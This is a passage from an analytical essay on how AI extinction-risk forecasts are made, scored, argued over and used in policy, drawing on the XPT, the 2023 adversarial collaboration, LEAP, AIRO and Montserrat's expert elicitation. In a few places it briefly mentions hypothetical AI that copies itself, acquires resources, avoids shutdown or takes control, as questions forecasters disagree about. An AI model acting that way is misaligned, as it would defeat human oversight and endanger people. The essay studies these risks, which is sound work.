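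Shared uncertainty also makes track records on AI harder to interpret. Suppose someone gives a 5% probability to each of 1,000 AI risks. If the risks are unrelated, about 50 should happen. If they all depend on one unknown fact about AI, either about 100 will happen or probably none will. In both cases, the person would look badly calibrated despite having stated their beliefs correctly, because 1,000 forecasts that share one big uncertainty can provide little more evidence than a single forecast.

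Some scholars want a scoring rule that punishes underestimates of existential risk more than overestimates, since underestimates could do far more harm. Karger and colleagues oppose this because they think it would confuse forecasters and damage their credibility. They think policymakers should weigh the harm from each kind of mistake after receiving honest forecasts, and that researchers should try to educate officials who ignore any risk below 1% instead of inflating the number.

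### Why nobody can be paid for being right

After extinction, nobody would be left to impose the log score's infinite penalty on a forecaster who had put the risk at zero. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, compares the problem to asking a consultant whether a firm will go bankrupt next quarter. If the firm pays only at the end of the quarter, and can't pay if it fails, the consultant does best by saying that the risk is zero. The forecast affects the fee only if the firm survives, and zero is the best forecast for a firm that survives.

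A forecaster might be promised a prize in 2100 for a good Brier score on human extinction. If humanity survives, the score is p², where p is the forecast probability of extinction, so a forecast of zero scores best. If humanity dies out, there is no prize. A forecaster who cared only about the money would therefore write 0% even if they believed 50%. This incentive lowers estimates, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that incentives raise them.

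Paying the forecaster in advance doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a sceptic gives a worried person £90 now, and the worried person promises to repay £100 in ten years if humanity still exists. Someone who puts the risk at 10% would expect to repay £90 on average, the same amount they received. But the deal is also a loan at about 1.1% interest a year, so anyone who can earn more than that in a savings account should accept it, even if they think the risk is zero.

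Most forecasters would survive a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity and could collect their rewards, but Lehmann doubts that this prospect would motivate experts much. They would also have to wait decades for most of the results.

### Rewarding people for predicting each other

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed a way to reward forecasts that nobody can check. The organiser recruits people with excellent forecasting records, divides them into two teams that can't communicate, and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains the idea using a Schelling point, an answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it. If forecasters expect the others to aim for the truth, the obvious choice is to aim for it too.

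Forecasters who are rewarded for giving the same answer could agree on more than one number. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. They win a prize if their answers all match. They could all write zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick internet search, or 500 million after building a serious model. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But suppose that Anna always does the serious work, the others know that someone does, and all of them expect serious work to lead to the same number. Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing the serious work too.

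In June 2021, Karger and colleagues ran a test with 1,284 online participants to see whether the method makes people more accurate. The participants answered ten questions about things such as Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices later that month. The organisers promised one group $100 prizes for the best Brier scores and another group the same prizes for coming closest to the answers of 17 superforecasters. They gave a control group prizes at random.

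The median standardised error (lower is better) was −0.53 for the group scored on real outcomes, −0.52 for the group predicting the superforecasters, and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which covered each person's whole range of estimates, the group predicting the superforecasters did slightly worse than the group scored on real outcomes.

This is good evidence that people try harder when someone scores them against skilled forecasters. It is weaker evidence about two teams predicting each other, because the organisers had promised the superforecasters prizes for accuracy about the real world. Lehmann points out that participants may have treated the superforecasters' answers as a good stand-in for the truth, but no group exists whose answers could be treated that way for extinction.

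In August 2020 Karger and colleagues had also tried the method with two teams of about a dozen top forecasters each. The teams estimated how 13 policies would affect deaths from Covid in the United States and ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. The finding that the method did as well as ordinary scoring came from the online experiment, though Narayanan and Kapoor attribute it to this exercise. The policy exercise had no comparison group, and nobody can observe what the policies would have done.

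One part of it could be checked against what happened, and it showed that forecasters can agree with each other and still be far off. Their combined median was 280,000 American deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. The actual figures were just under 379,000 in 2020 and nearly 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021.

Of the 19 forecasters who answered a survey afterwards, seven said that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, by about 15% on average. An error of that size would be negligible in a forecast of extinction, where estimates differ by factors of hundreds, but forecasters would be much more tempted to misreport their beliefs. Someone who believes the risk is 20%, and expects the other team's median to be 1%, earns most by writing 1%. The 2022 plan by Karger and colleagues would ask forecasters separately for their own estimate and their prediction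 of the other team's median. This would show the difference between the two, but the forecasters would be paid only for the prediction.

Private knowledge causes a similar problem. Lehmann describes a game that rewards two players for giving a picture the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. An employee of an AI company who has seen worrying test results for an unreleased model would likewise earn more by ignoring them. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. That may work for an article in an uncommon language, but adding more outsiders doesn't help them find a secret that a company keeps well.

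Cheating is another risk. In one experiment that Lehmann reviews, people repeatedly played a simple game that used a related method, and they soon learned to coordinate on false answers that paid better. People who received a flat fee were more honest. Lehmann examined more than 25 methods for rewarding answers that nobody can check and does not yet recommend using them, because there is limited evidence that they work. But the review includes a study of unlikely events by Atanasov and colleagues, in which scoring people against a combined estimate helped about as much as using the Brier score.

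The biggest problem with using reciprocal scoring for AI extinction is that its mathematical model assumes each person's research produces an unbiased signal, so more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth. If all the research on AI extinction leads people to the same few speculative arguments, more effort may only make them better at guessing what others have read.

### Asking AI models instead

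The Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) relies on the forecasting track record of AI models. In July 2026 an AI model matched the superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of forecasting ability. The institute cites this as a reason to take AI models' forecasts of catastrophe seriously.

AIRO uses the eligible models that score highest on a general index of AI capability, with at most one from each family. At its launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. The Forecasting Research Institute takes the unweighted median of their answers, so a model with a better forecasting record counts no more than the others. On 10 September 2026 the median probability that AI would cause the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity was 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by the end of 2030 and 6% by the end of 2050.

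The four forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Their median, the average of the middle two, was 6%, so both of those must have been between 4.5% and 7.5%. Three models therefore gave roughly similar forecasts, and Opus 5's was much lower. With so few models, a change of two percentage points in one of the middle forecasts can move the median by one point. A few weeks later, Harford gave the figure for 2050 as less than 5%. Both figures could be right, because AIRO runs every week, but a change that size over a few weeks may be due more to noise than to new information about 2050.

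The forecasts also imply that the risk will rise quickly. It goes from 0.01% in the first year to 0.47% by the end of 2030, so the annual risk after the first year averages about 14 times higher. That could be reasonable if AI is improving fast, but it also means that a year without a catastrophe would give us almost no evidence about whether the models are right.

The models may also be repeating earlier human forecasts, which are easy to find in a web search. Hadshar gives the experts' medians from the 2022 tournament, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a similar question that LEAP's experts answered in May and June 2026.

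| AI-caused catastrophe by the end of | AIRO models, 2026 | XPT experts, 2022 | LEAP experts, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.35% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 5% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 12% | 5% |

The models' figures are very close to those of the XPT experts. The models may have copied them, but models trained on human writing might also reach similar numbers by following similar arguments, and these models could also have found the newer LEAP estimates, which are much lower. If the models did start from the XPT figures, treating AIRO as a second opinion would count the XPT estimates twice.

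Researchers could test whether AI models' estimates depend on human forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute has each model list the main sources it relied on, so researchers could count how often those include human forecasts. They could also run the models without access to human forecasts, or show some models a false forecast ten times higher than the real one and see whether their estimates rise.

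### Whether skill carries over

ForecastBench has no questions about anything much like extinction. Its questions come from prediction markets and from databases on topics such as armed conflicts, economic statistics and share prices, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the benchmark includes only yes-or-no questions and doesn't test how well forecasters update as news arrives. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a reason to stress these gaps, but it describes them accurately.

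Some evidence suggests that people's forecasting skill is fairly general. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) used laboratory tests to measure whether superforecasters' judgements were logically coherent, treated similar cases alike and distinguished between different ones. The superforecasters did at least as well as less accurate forecasters and students. These habits are useful for estimating extinction risk, but a person can have all of them and still start from a badly wrong belief about AI.

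AI models' forecasting skill seems to vary more with the type of question. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested models about a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens, than on ordinary ones. AIRO relies on models' ability to answer conditional questions when it asks them how the risk would change if AI improved faster than expected. Each model's forecast for 2030 rose when it assumed faster progress, typically by a factor of 1.42, but the models' record on ordinary questions gives little reason to trust that factor.

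Both people and models are particularly bad at forecasting AI progress. In the summer of 2026, leading forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI agents solved one in September. One such miss is weak evidence against them, because events with a 5% chance sometimes happen, but forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. The misses may all come from one mistaken belief about the speed of progress, in which case they are closer to a single error than to dozens. Or the usual forecasting method, which starts from past rates of change and adjusts slightly, may work badly for AI.

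Asking a model to adopt the views of people who expect very fast progress doesn't seem to help. The institute's researchers told Astral Codex Ten that the model just raises all its AI-related estimates, without working out what those views imply.

Researchers can get more practice material from simulations. The institute is testing models on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can replay the same situation many times and change one thing. Karger and colleagues proposed using simulated worlds to train people to judge probabilities below 1%. A simulation could easily supply the thousands of rare events needed to tell F from G. But it would show who is good at forecasting rare events in that simulation, where the designers would have to set how often disasters happen.

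In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, Hickman gives weight to track records on questions about AI itself, because a group that keeps being right about the pace of AI progress probably understands what drives it. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that skill at predicting AI milestones is evidence of skill at predicting later ones, but they don't extend this to predicting extinction.

How much a track record can show about whose extinction estimate to trust depends on whether people who disagree about extinction also disagree about earlier events. Suppose a pessimist puts the risk of extinction at 10% and a sceptic puts it at 0.01%. The pessimist also sees a 30% chance that an AI accident will kill at least 1,000 people by the end of 2028, while the sceptic sees a 3% chance. If such an accident happens by then, the evidence favours the pessimist by ten to one. If it doesn't, the evidence favours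 the sceptic by 0.97/0.70, or about 1.4 to one. Several years of such questions could change an undecided person's opinion considerably, provided that each forecaster's short-range and long-range forecasts come from the same beliefs about AI.

But the pessimist may think AI will be quite safe until it becomes far more capable than people, and then suddenly very dangerous. That pessimist would also say 3%, and so get the same score as the sceptic whatever happened. The most worried XPT participants made roughly this kind of forecast, so their short-range record can't show whether they are right about extinction, however many questions they answer.

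## Why experts and forecasters give such different numbers

Track records can't settle who is right about extinction, but worried people and sceptics can still try to persuade each other. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought the two sides together to try this, first in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 and then in a smaller project in 2023. Few participants changed their minds, but the second project clarified what they disagree about.

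### Four months of argument

The XPT's 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, disease and other dangers. Karger described the tournament's four stages in an interview that Rodriguez and Harris published. Participants first made forecasts in private, then revised them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. Finally, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could revise its own again.

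Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash. For dates after 2030 the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other participants' answers. Hadshar gives the final medians for extinction caused by AI:

| By the end of | AI experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
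| 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 200 |
| 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% | 37 |
| 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |

The AI experts also disagreed among themselves. Only 29 answered, and the middle half of their answers for 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. At least a quarter of them therefore gave a lower figure than the typical superforecaster.

The experts gave higher estimates than the superforecasters for dangers that depend on what people will do, but not for those where scientists can count past events. Both groups put the risk of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids, at about 0.004% by 2100. For nuclear war, the specialists said 0.55% and the superforecasters 0.07%, a ratio almost as large as the one for AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high ones for nuclear war and disease, so part of the disagreement may be about how fragile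 civilisation is.

The gap narrowed a little. In the first stage, the AI experts' median for 2100 was 6% and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. The difference later fell from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the ratio fell only from 12 to 8. Karger gives this little weight, because news about AI safety during those months, rather than the superforecasters' arguments, could have reassured the experts. Also, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and those who left may have held different views.

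Several participants blamed the format. They argued in written comments with people they knew mostly as anonymous usernames, and one recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, thought 59 questions were far too many and that the teams should have focused on a few central disagreements. He also found that many superforecasters saw recent AI progress as the kind of hype that had led to disappointment before, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. Other participants remembered some careless answers, including higher probabilities for an event by 2030 than for the same event by 2050.

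People who were better at predicting other participants' answers tended to give lower risk estimates. Among the AI experts, the best fifth (only five people) gave a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for the whole group. That would be a reason to prefer the low figures if people with this skill also forecast the distant future more accurately, but nobody knows whether they do. The superforecasters predicted other participants' answers better than the experts did, but only because they were better at predicting each other, which may just mean that they had already discussed such questions together.

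### What the question left out

The XPT counted an outcome as extinction only if the human population fell below 5,000, which is much narrower than what most people mean by p(doom). Someone who expects AI to take permanent control but leave a million people alive could give a p(doom) of 50% and still answer 1% in the tournament. Participants emphasized this distinction, and one team argued that an AI at war with humanity would have no more reason to wipe out people in remote places than to wipe out raccoons.

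The narrow definition lowered both groups' numbers but explains little of the difference between them. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, the AI experts' median was 12%, still about six times the superforecasters' 2.13%. The experts' median for extinction was a quarter of their median for catastrophe, and the superforecasters' was a little under a fifth. Medians are only a rough guide here, but the two groups apparently held similar views on how likely such a catastrophe would be to cause extinction, and disagreed mainly about whether AI would cause the catastrophe.

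Different expectations about the speed of AI progress don't explain the gap either. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100, assuming that artificial general intelligence had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 1% and the AI experts' was 6%. When the deadline was extended to 2200, the medians were 3% and 7%. Only 23 experts answered, and the question covered extinction from any cause. But extending the deadline by a century narrowed the gap far more than asking everyone to assume the same technology.

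### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people, a single subject and video calls. It called the project an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. The 11 worried participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in effective altruism. Because the organisers picked people who disagreed strongly, the gap between the groups doesn't show how divided experts are in general.

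The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, and the typical worried participant spent 31. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, though many of those who changed their estimates didn't attribute the change to the discussions.

Existential catastrophe here meant, roughly, extinction or the collapse of civilisation. A takeover in which AI left most people alive and the economy growing would apparently not have counted. As a check, the organisers also asked for the chance that more than 60% of humanity would die within some five-year period before 2100. The worried group said 32% and the sceptics 1%, a ratio of 32, compared with about 170 for existential catastrophe.

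Participants spent much of their time looking for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's mind. To be useful, a crux had to have an answer by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Karger told Rodriguez that the sceptics gave this about a 1% chance and would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it happened.

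These numbers also determine what the sceptics should think if it doesn't happen. Their two possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each is, have to average out to the present one:

0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0.091% ≈ 0.1%

The sceptics were 99% sure that the answer would only lower their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to about 0.09%. A positive result would raise it to about 1%, but because they didn't expect one, they didn't expect to learn much from the question.

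A positive result might not bring the two sides together either, because both would raise their estimates. Suppose it raised a worried participant's estimate from 25% to 30% and a sceptic's from 0.1% to 1%. The gap between them would grow from about 25 percentage points to 29, although the ratio of their estimates would fall from 250 to 30.

Resolving one of the best cruxes would, on average, close 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between the median pair of participants, or about 5% of the gap. Nobody had applied these measures to AI questions before, so it is hard to judge how disappointing that is. The institute also points out that if a single near-term question could settle most of a disagreement, people would probably disagree less already.

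The worried group and the sceptics wanted different evidence. The most informative questions for the worried group were mostly about research into controlling AI, although a war between major powers would also have changed their estimates a lot. The sceptics wanted to see whether AI would help to create lethal technologies or would try to gain power in harmful ways. Neither group would have learned much from AI's near-term effects on the economy or from many ordinary measures of AI ability. For both, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds.

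### What they still disagreed about

Both groups thought powerful AI was very likely this century. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at the mental side of more than 95% of economically relevant work. They disagreed much more about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The typical worried participant said 2045, and the typical sceptic said 2450.

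The groups came closest to agreeing on a question about the next thousand years, which covered a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, a huge fall in population and very low well-being. The worried group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. Many sceptics evidently expect serious trouble from AI, but mostly in later centuries. This agreement shouldn't be treated as a reliable forecast, since nobody has a record of predicting anything a thousand years ahead.

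For this century, the groups disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people at everything and how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction. They also disagreed about whether killing everyone would remain difficult for such an AI and how well society would respond to the danger.

These disagreements came from different starting points. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group began from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Neither side had a way to show that its reference class was the right one.

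The worried group was also more willing to trust multi-step theoretical arguments. One reader of the institute's summary suspected special pleading if the group trusted such arguments only about AI. Another replied that predicting a break with history requires a longer argument than predicting more of the same.

Perhaps more importantly, a third reader noticed that the worried group began its summary of its own position with the claim that "non-extinction requires many things to go right", and that the sceptics left this out when they summarised that position. If extinction requires six things to happen, each with an 80% chance given the ones before, its probability is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. If survival requires six such things, the probability of extinction is about 74%. Much of the argument is therefore about which outcome to expect by default. The institute judged that each group could summarise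 the other's arguments well, but the sceptics seem to have missed this one.

### Whether sceptics have simply not heard the arguments

The sceptics in the 2023 project had spent weeks reading about AI risk, which most AI researchers have never done. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI researchers, engineers and students how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety and what they thought of the risks. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal will tend to seek some of the same things along the way, such as its own survival. Only 21% knew the term well or fairly well.

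Respondents who were more familiar with the term were less likely to agree that people can always switch off an AI that behaves badly. The correlation was −0.30, the strongest Field reports between knowledge of safety ideas and beliefs about risk, which means that familiarity accounts for about 9% of the variation in the answers. Familiarity was almost uncorrelated (0.09) with agreeing that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

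Of all respondents, 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned, while 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are consistent, which is a reason not to sort researchers into believers and deniers.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. The causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to learn the vocabulary. Ten of the respondents were AI safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship that funded the survey, and they would have strengthened the correlation between familiarity and concern whichever came first. About 90% of the 1,090 people Field emailed didn't reply, and people interested in the subject may have been more likely to respond.

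In the survey's one experiment, each respondent read one of four short texts, assigned at random. Three were warnings about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Respondents' opinions hardly changed, whichever text they read. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but even in the much longer 2023 collaboration, the sceptics' median rose by only 0.02 percentage points. Ignorance of the arguments may explain why some AI researchers are relaxed about the risk, but it can't explain why sceptics who know the arguments well remain unconvinced.

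### Whose forecasts have done better so far

Of the 38 XPT questions that the Forecasting Research Institute has checked against what happened, four were about how well AI would do on particular tests. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
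| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to one. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so together they may provide little more evidence than a single result, which would favour the experts by between two and four to one.

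Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. The experts also predicted nearly twice as much carbon capture from the air as the superforecasters did, and both figures were far too high. Specialists may generally expect rapid progress in their own fields, an expectation that happened to be more accurate for AI than for hydrogen.

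Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy was almost uncorrelated with estimates of existential risk. This doesn't show that people who are worried about extinction and people who aren't are equally likely to be right about it, because few of the questions were about AI. Karger had also told Rodriguez in 2024 that he expected a muddled result, because participants who disagreed about the risk had made similar short-term forecasts.

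In more recent forecasts, AI experts predicted the speed of AI progress more accurately than superforecasters did. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of predictions with what had happened. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

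The experts' errors could still be very large. In December 2024, the median forecast from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI wouldn't solve a math problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of those problems in September 2026. Todd, who was more bullish than most forecasters on other tests, had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

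Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have had no large effect on economic growth or employment by now. The sceptics in the 2023 project relied on the idea that the world changes slowly, which so far has been much truer of the economy than of AI research.

### Why faster progress doesn't settle the risk

A sceptic who has underestimated AI should expect powerful systems sooner. How much this raises their estimate of catastrophe depends on why the estimate was low. The sceptics in the 2023 project already gave powerful AI a 90% chance by 2100. If a catastrophe requires such AI, their 0.12% works out as:

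0.90 × 0.13% ≈ 0.12%

The second number is the chance of catastrophe once powerful AI exists. If the sceptics became certain that powerful AI was coming, their overall estimate would rise only from 0.12% to 0.13%. For the worried group, the same calculation gives about 23%. Almost all of the disagreement is about this chance, which scores on mathematics tests don't measure directly.

Superforecasters now expect advanced AI about as soon as experts do. In the XPT, experts expected a version of advanced AI by 2046, and superforecasters by 2060. In 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported medians of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, using a different definition. Someone could now agree with a superforecaster about when AI will match skilled professionals but disagree widely about what happens next.

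The calculation does leave out speed. An AI that arrives in 2030 may be more dangerous than the same AI in 2090, because governments and researchers would have had less time to prepare. The ninth wave of the LEAP panel, in May and June 2026, asked about this. Panellists estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years. They did so for two possible worlds, one in which AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The experts' medians were:

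| Catastrophe by the end of | Slow progress | No assumption | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by five for 2050 and 2100, and by about twelve for 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that optimists and pessimists both attributed this to society having less time to adapt. So evidence of fast progress should make most people more worried, and someone who assumed slow progress should raise their estimate considerably.

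But the typical expert who imagines AI surpassing the best humans by 2030 still sees only a 10% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100. A fivefold increase is also small compared with the gap between the sceptics and the worried group in the 2023 project. It would raise a sceptic's estimate from 0.12% to 0.6%, less than a thirtieth of the worried group's 20%.

### Agreement about smaller disasters

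LEAP also asked about a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62% and the median superforecaster at 70%, while the public said 35%. Both experts and superforecasters thought that such a disaster, if it happens, is as likely as not to come by 2035. They most often had in mind cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

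Superforecasters gave low estimates of extinction even though they were, if anything, more confident than the experts that AI would do serious damage. The disagreement is about how likely such damage is to grow. The smallest disaster that counts as serious damage kills 50 people, while a global catastrophe kills more than 800 million.

The two groups gave such similar answers that whether the disaster happens would reveal little about which of them to trust. The evidence would favour the superforecasters by 70 to 62 if it happened, and the experts by 38 to 30 if it didn't. A deadly AI accident would not prove the sceptics wrong, because most of these superforecasters expected one.

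People may draw opposite lessons from such an accident. Some LEAP forecasters expected smaller disasters to push governments to adopt protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. They would have reason to lower their estimates after an accident followed by effective rules. Someone who thinks governments will fail to respond, or that the most dangerous AI will give no warning, would raise their estimate. Events in the following months could therefore be more informative than the accident itself.

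### What averaging can't fix

With no way to tell which group is right, a reader might average their forecasts. On the XPT questions whose answers are known, the median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual forecast, but it didn't beat a simple extension of past trends.

Averaging helps because people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. If n forecasters make errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two people's errors is r, then:

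typical error of the average = typical individual error × √(r + (1 − r)/n)

If 100 forecasters make uncorrelated errors, the typical error of their average is 10% of an individual's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is 71%, and adding a million more forecasters would reduce it only to 70.7%.

Averaging forecasts does not remove an error that the forecasters share, as the four AI tests show. On average, the superforecasters had given the actual results a probability of 9.7% and the experts 24.6%, so any average of the two figures would also have been too low. Forecasts of extinction could share an error in either direction, because participants read many of the same sources and will never learn whether they were right.

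When a group is split, the average also depends on whom the organisers invited. If all 11 sceptics in the 2023 project had answered 0.12% and all 11 worried experts 20%, adding one more sceptic would have made the median 0.12%, and adding one more worried expert instead would have made it 20%. The mean would have stayed close to 10% in both cases, but only because the organisers had chosen to recruit equal numbers from each side.

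## What governments can justifiably do with such numbers

Because experts and forecasters disagree so widely, a government that wants to act on a probability of human extinction from AI has to choose whose estimate to use and defend that choice to people who lose money or freedom as a result. Narayanan and Kapoor think no government could defend such a choice with the figures published so far.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare these forecasts with odds on the Kentucky Derby. A tipster doesn't have to give reasons, because people can ignore the tip. People can't ignore a law, so officials who restrict them because of a probability should be able to explain it, and they can do so only if the forecaster has explained it to them. Political philosophers call this requirement public justification. Narayanan and Kapoor write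 that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a ban on open models, which anyone can download, run and alter. The ban would mostly harm the people and companies who benefit from such models, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a government could persuade them to accept it by citing a speculative risk.

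Narayanan and Kapoor set a lower bar for measures that restrict nobody. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, contrasts licences for AI developers with public money for defences against AI risks. In their experience, many of the scholars who opposed California's AI safety bill in 2024 did so because they thought the state was exceeding its authority by acting on premises they didn't share.

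The same principle explains why they place the burden of proof on high estimates. They say anyone who demanded restrictions because of a low estimate would have to justify that estimate too.

### Replies to the argument

Someone who reasonably fears that AI will kill them could use Narayanan and Kapoor's principle to object that a government also relies on a controversial belief when it lets companies build such systems, namely that the risk is small enough to accept. This fits Grace's point that every policy contains a guess. But the principle doesn't support the objection, because it covers only limits that the state places on freedom, not dangers that the state allows. Whether it should cover both is a question about what governments are for, which better forecasts wouldn't settle.

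Many voters might accept restrictions anyway. TheZvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, quotes polling from autumn 2026 in which 64% of American voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Large majorities in both parties wanted immediate government action on AI, although voters ranked AI only 22nd of 39 issues. Public justification requires more than a majority, since it is meant to protect people who lose the vote. But if every reasonable objector had a veto, governments would also have to give up much ordinary regulation.

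Readers of AI as Normal Technology raised other objections. One argued that if many national security specialists put the chance of Russia using nuclear weapons within a year at about 5%, a government would be foolish to ignore them, even though nobody would think they had measured it. Another argued that if governments received reliable but vague news that aliens would arrive in 20 years, preparing would be worth a great deal of money, despite the lack of a reference class or theory.

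The Russian example is a good argument for paying attention to expert opinion but a weaker one for restrictions, because a government could respond with diplomacy and civil defence, which limit few people's freedom. In the alien example, everyone accepts that the aliens are coming, whereas many sceptics doubt that anyone will soon build an AI system powerful enough to take over.

### How Montserrat used experts' probabilities

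Governments sometimes rely partly on experts' probabilities when they restrict people's lives. In July 1995 the Soufrière Hills volcano began erupting on Montserrat, a British territory in the Caribbean. In June 1997 it killed at least 19 people who had entered an exclusion zone. By the end of that year the zone covered more than half the island, and about 8,000 of its 12,000 inhabitants had left.

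That December, volcanologists met in Antigua to estimate the chances of different kinds of eruption. Baxter, Woo and Pomonis (1998), in *Preliminary Assessment of Volcanic Risk on Montserrat*, used the results to estimate how many people might die over the next six months. They built an event tree like those used for nuclear reactors. They could use physical models for some branches, such as how far an explosion would throw rocks, but needed the volcanologists' judgement for many others.

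The organisers gave more weight to the volcanologists who did well on test questions, a method that the risk analyst Roger Cooke and two colleagues first proposed in 1988. Colson and Cooke (2018) explain in *Expert Elicitation* that the questions come from the experts' own field and have answers that the analysts already know or will soon learn. For each quantity, an expert gives a best estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

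An expert who gives ten such ranges should expect one of the true values to fall outside its range. If three do, the expert may just have been unlucky, since a perfectly calibrated expert would have three or more misses 7% of the time. The chance is only about 1% for four or more misses and 0.2% for five or more. The analysts use a probability of this kind as the expert's accuracy score and multiply it by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges.

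Suppose one expert has an accuracy score of 0.5 and an information score of 1, while another has much narrower ranges but misses far more often:

- careful expert: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
- overconfident expert: 0.002 × 3 = 0.006

If these were the only two experts, the overconfident one would get about 1% of the weight. In practice that expert might get none, because experts whose accuracy scores fall below a cutoff get zero weight. Accuracy scores usually vary far more than information scores, which differ by a factor of about three, so experts can't make up for poor accuracy by giving precise answers.

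These tests seem necessary. In 33 studies that used the method between 2006 and 2015, Colson and Cooke found that fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate. A survey such as ESPAI gives every respondent the same weight and has no test questions to identify the inaccurate ones.

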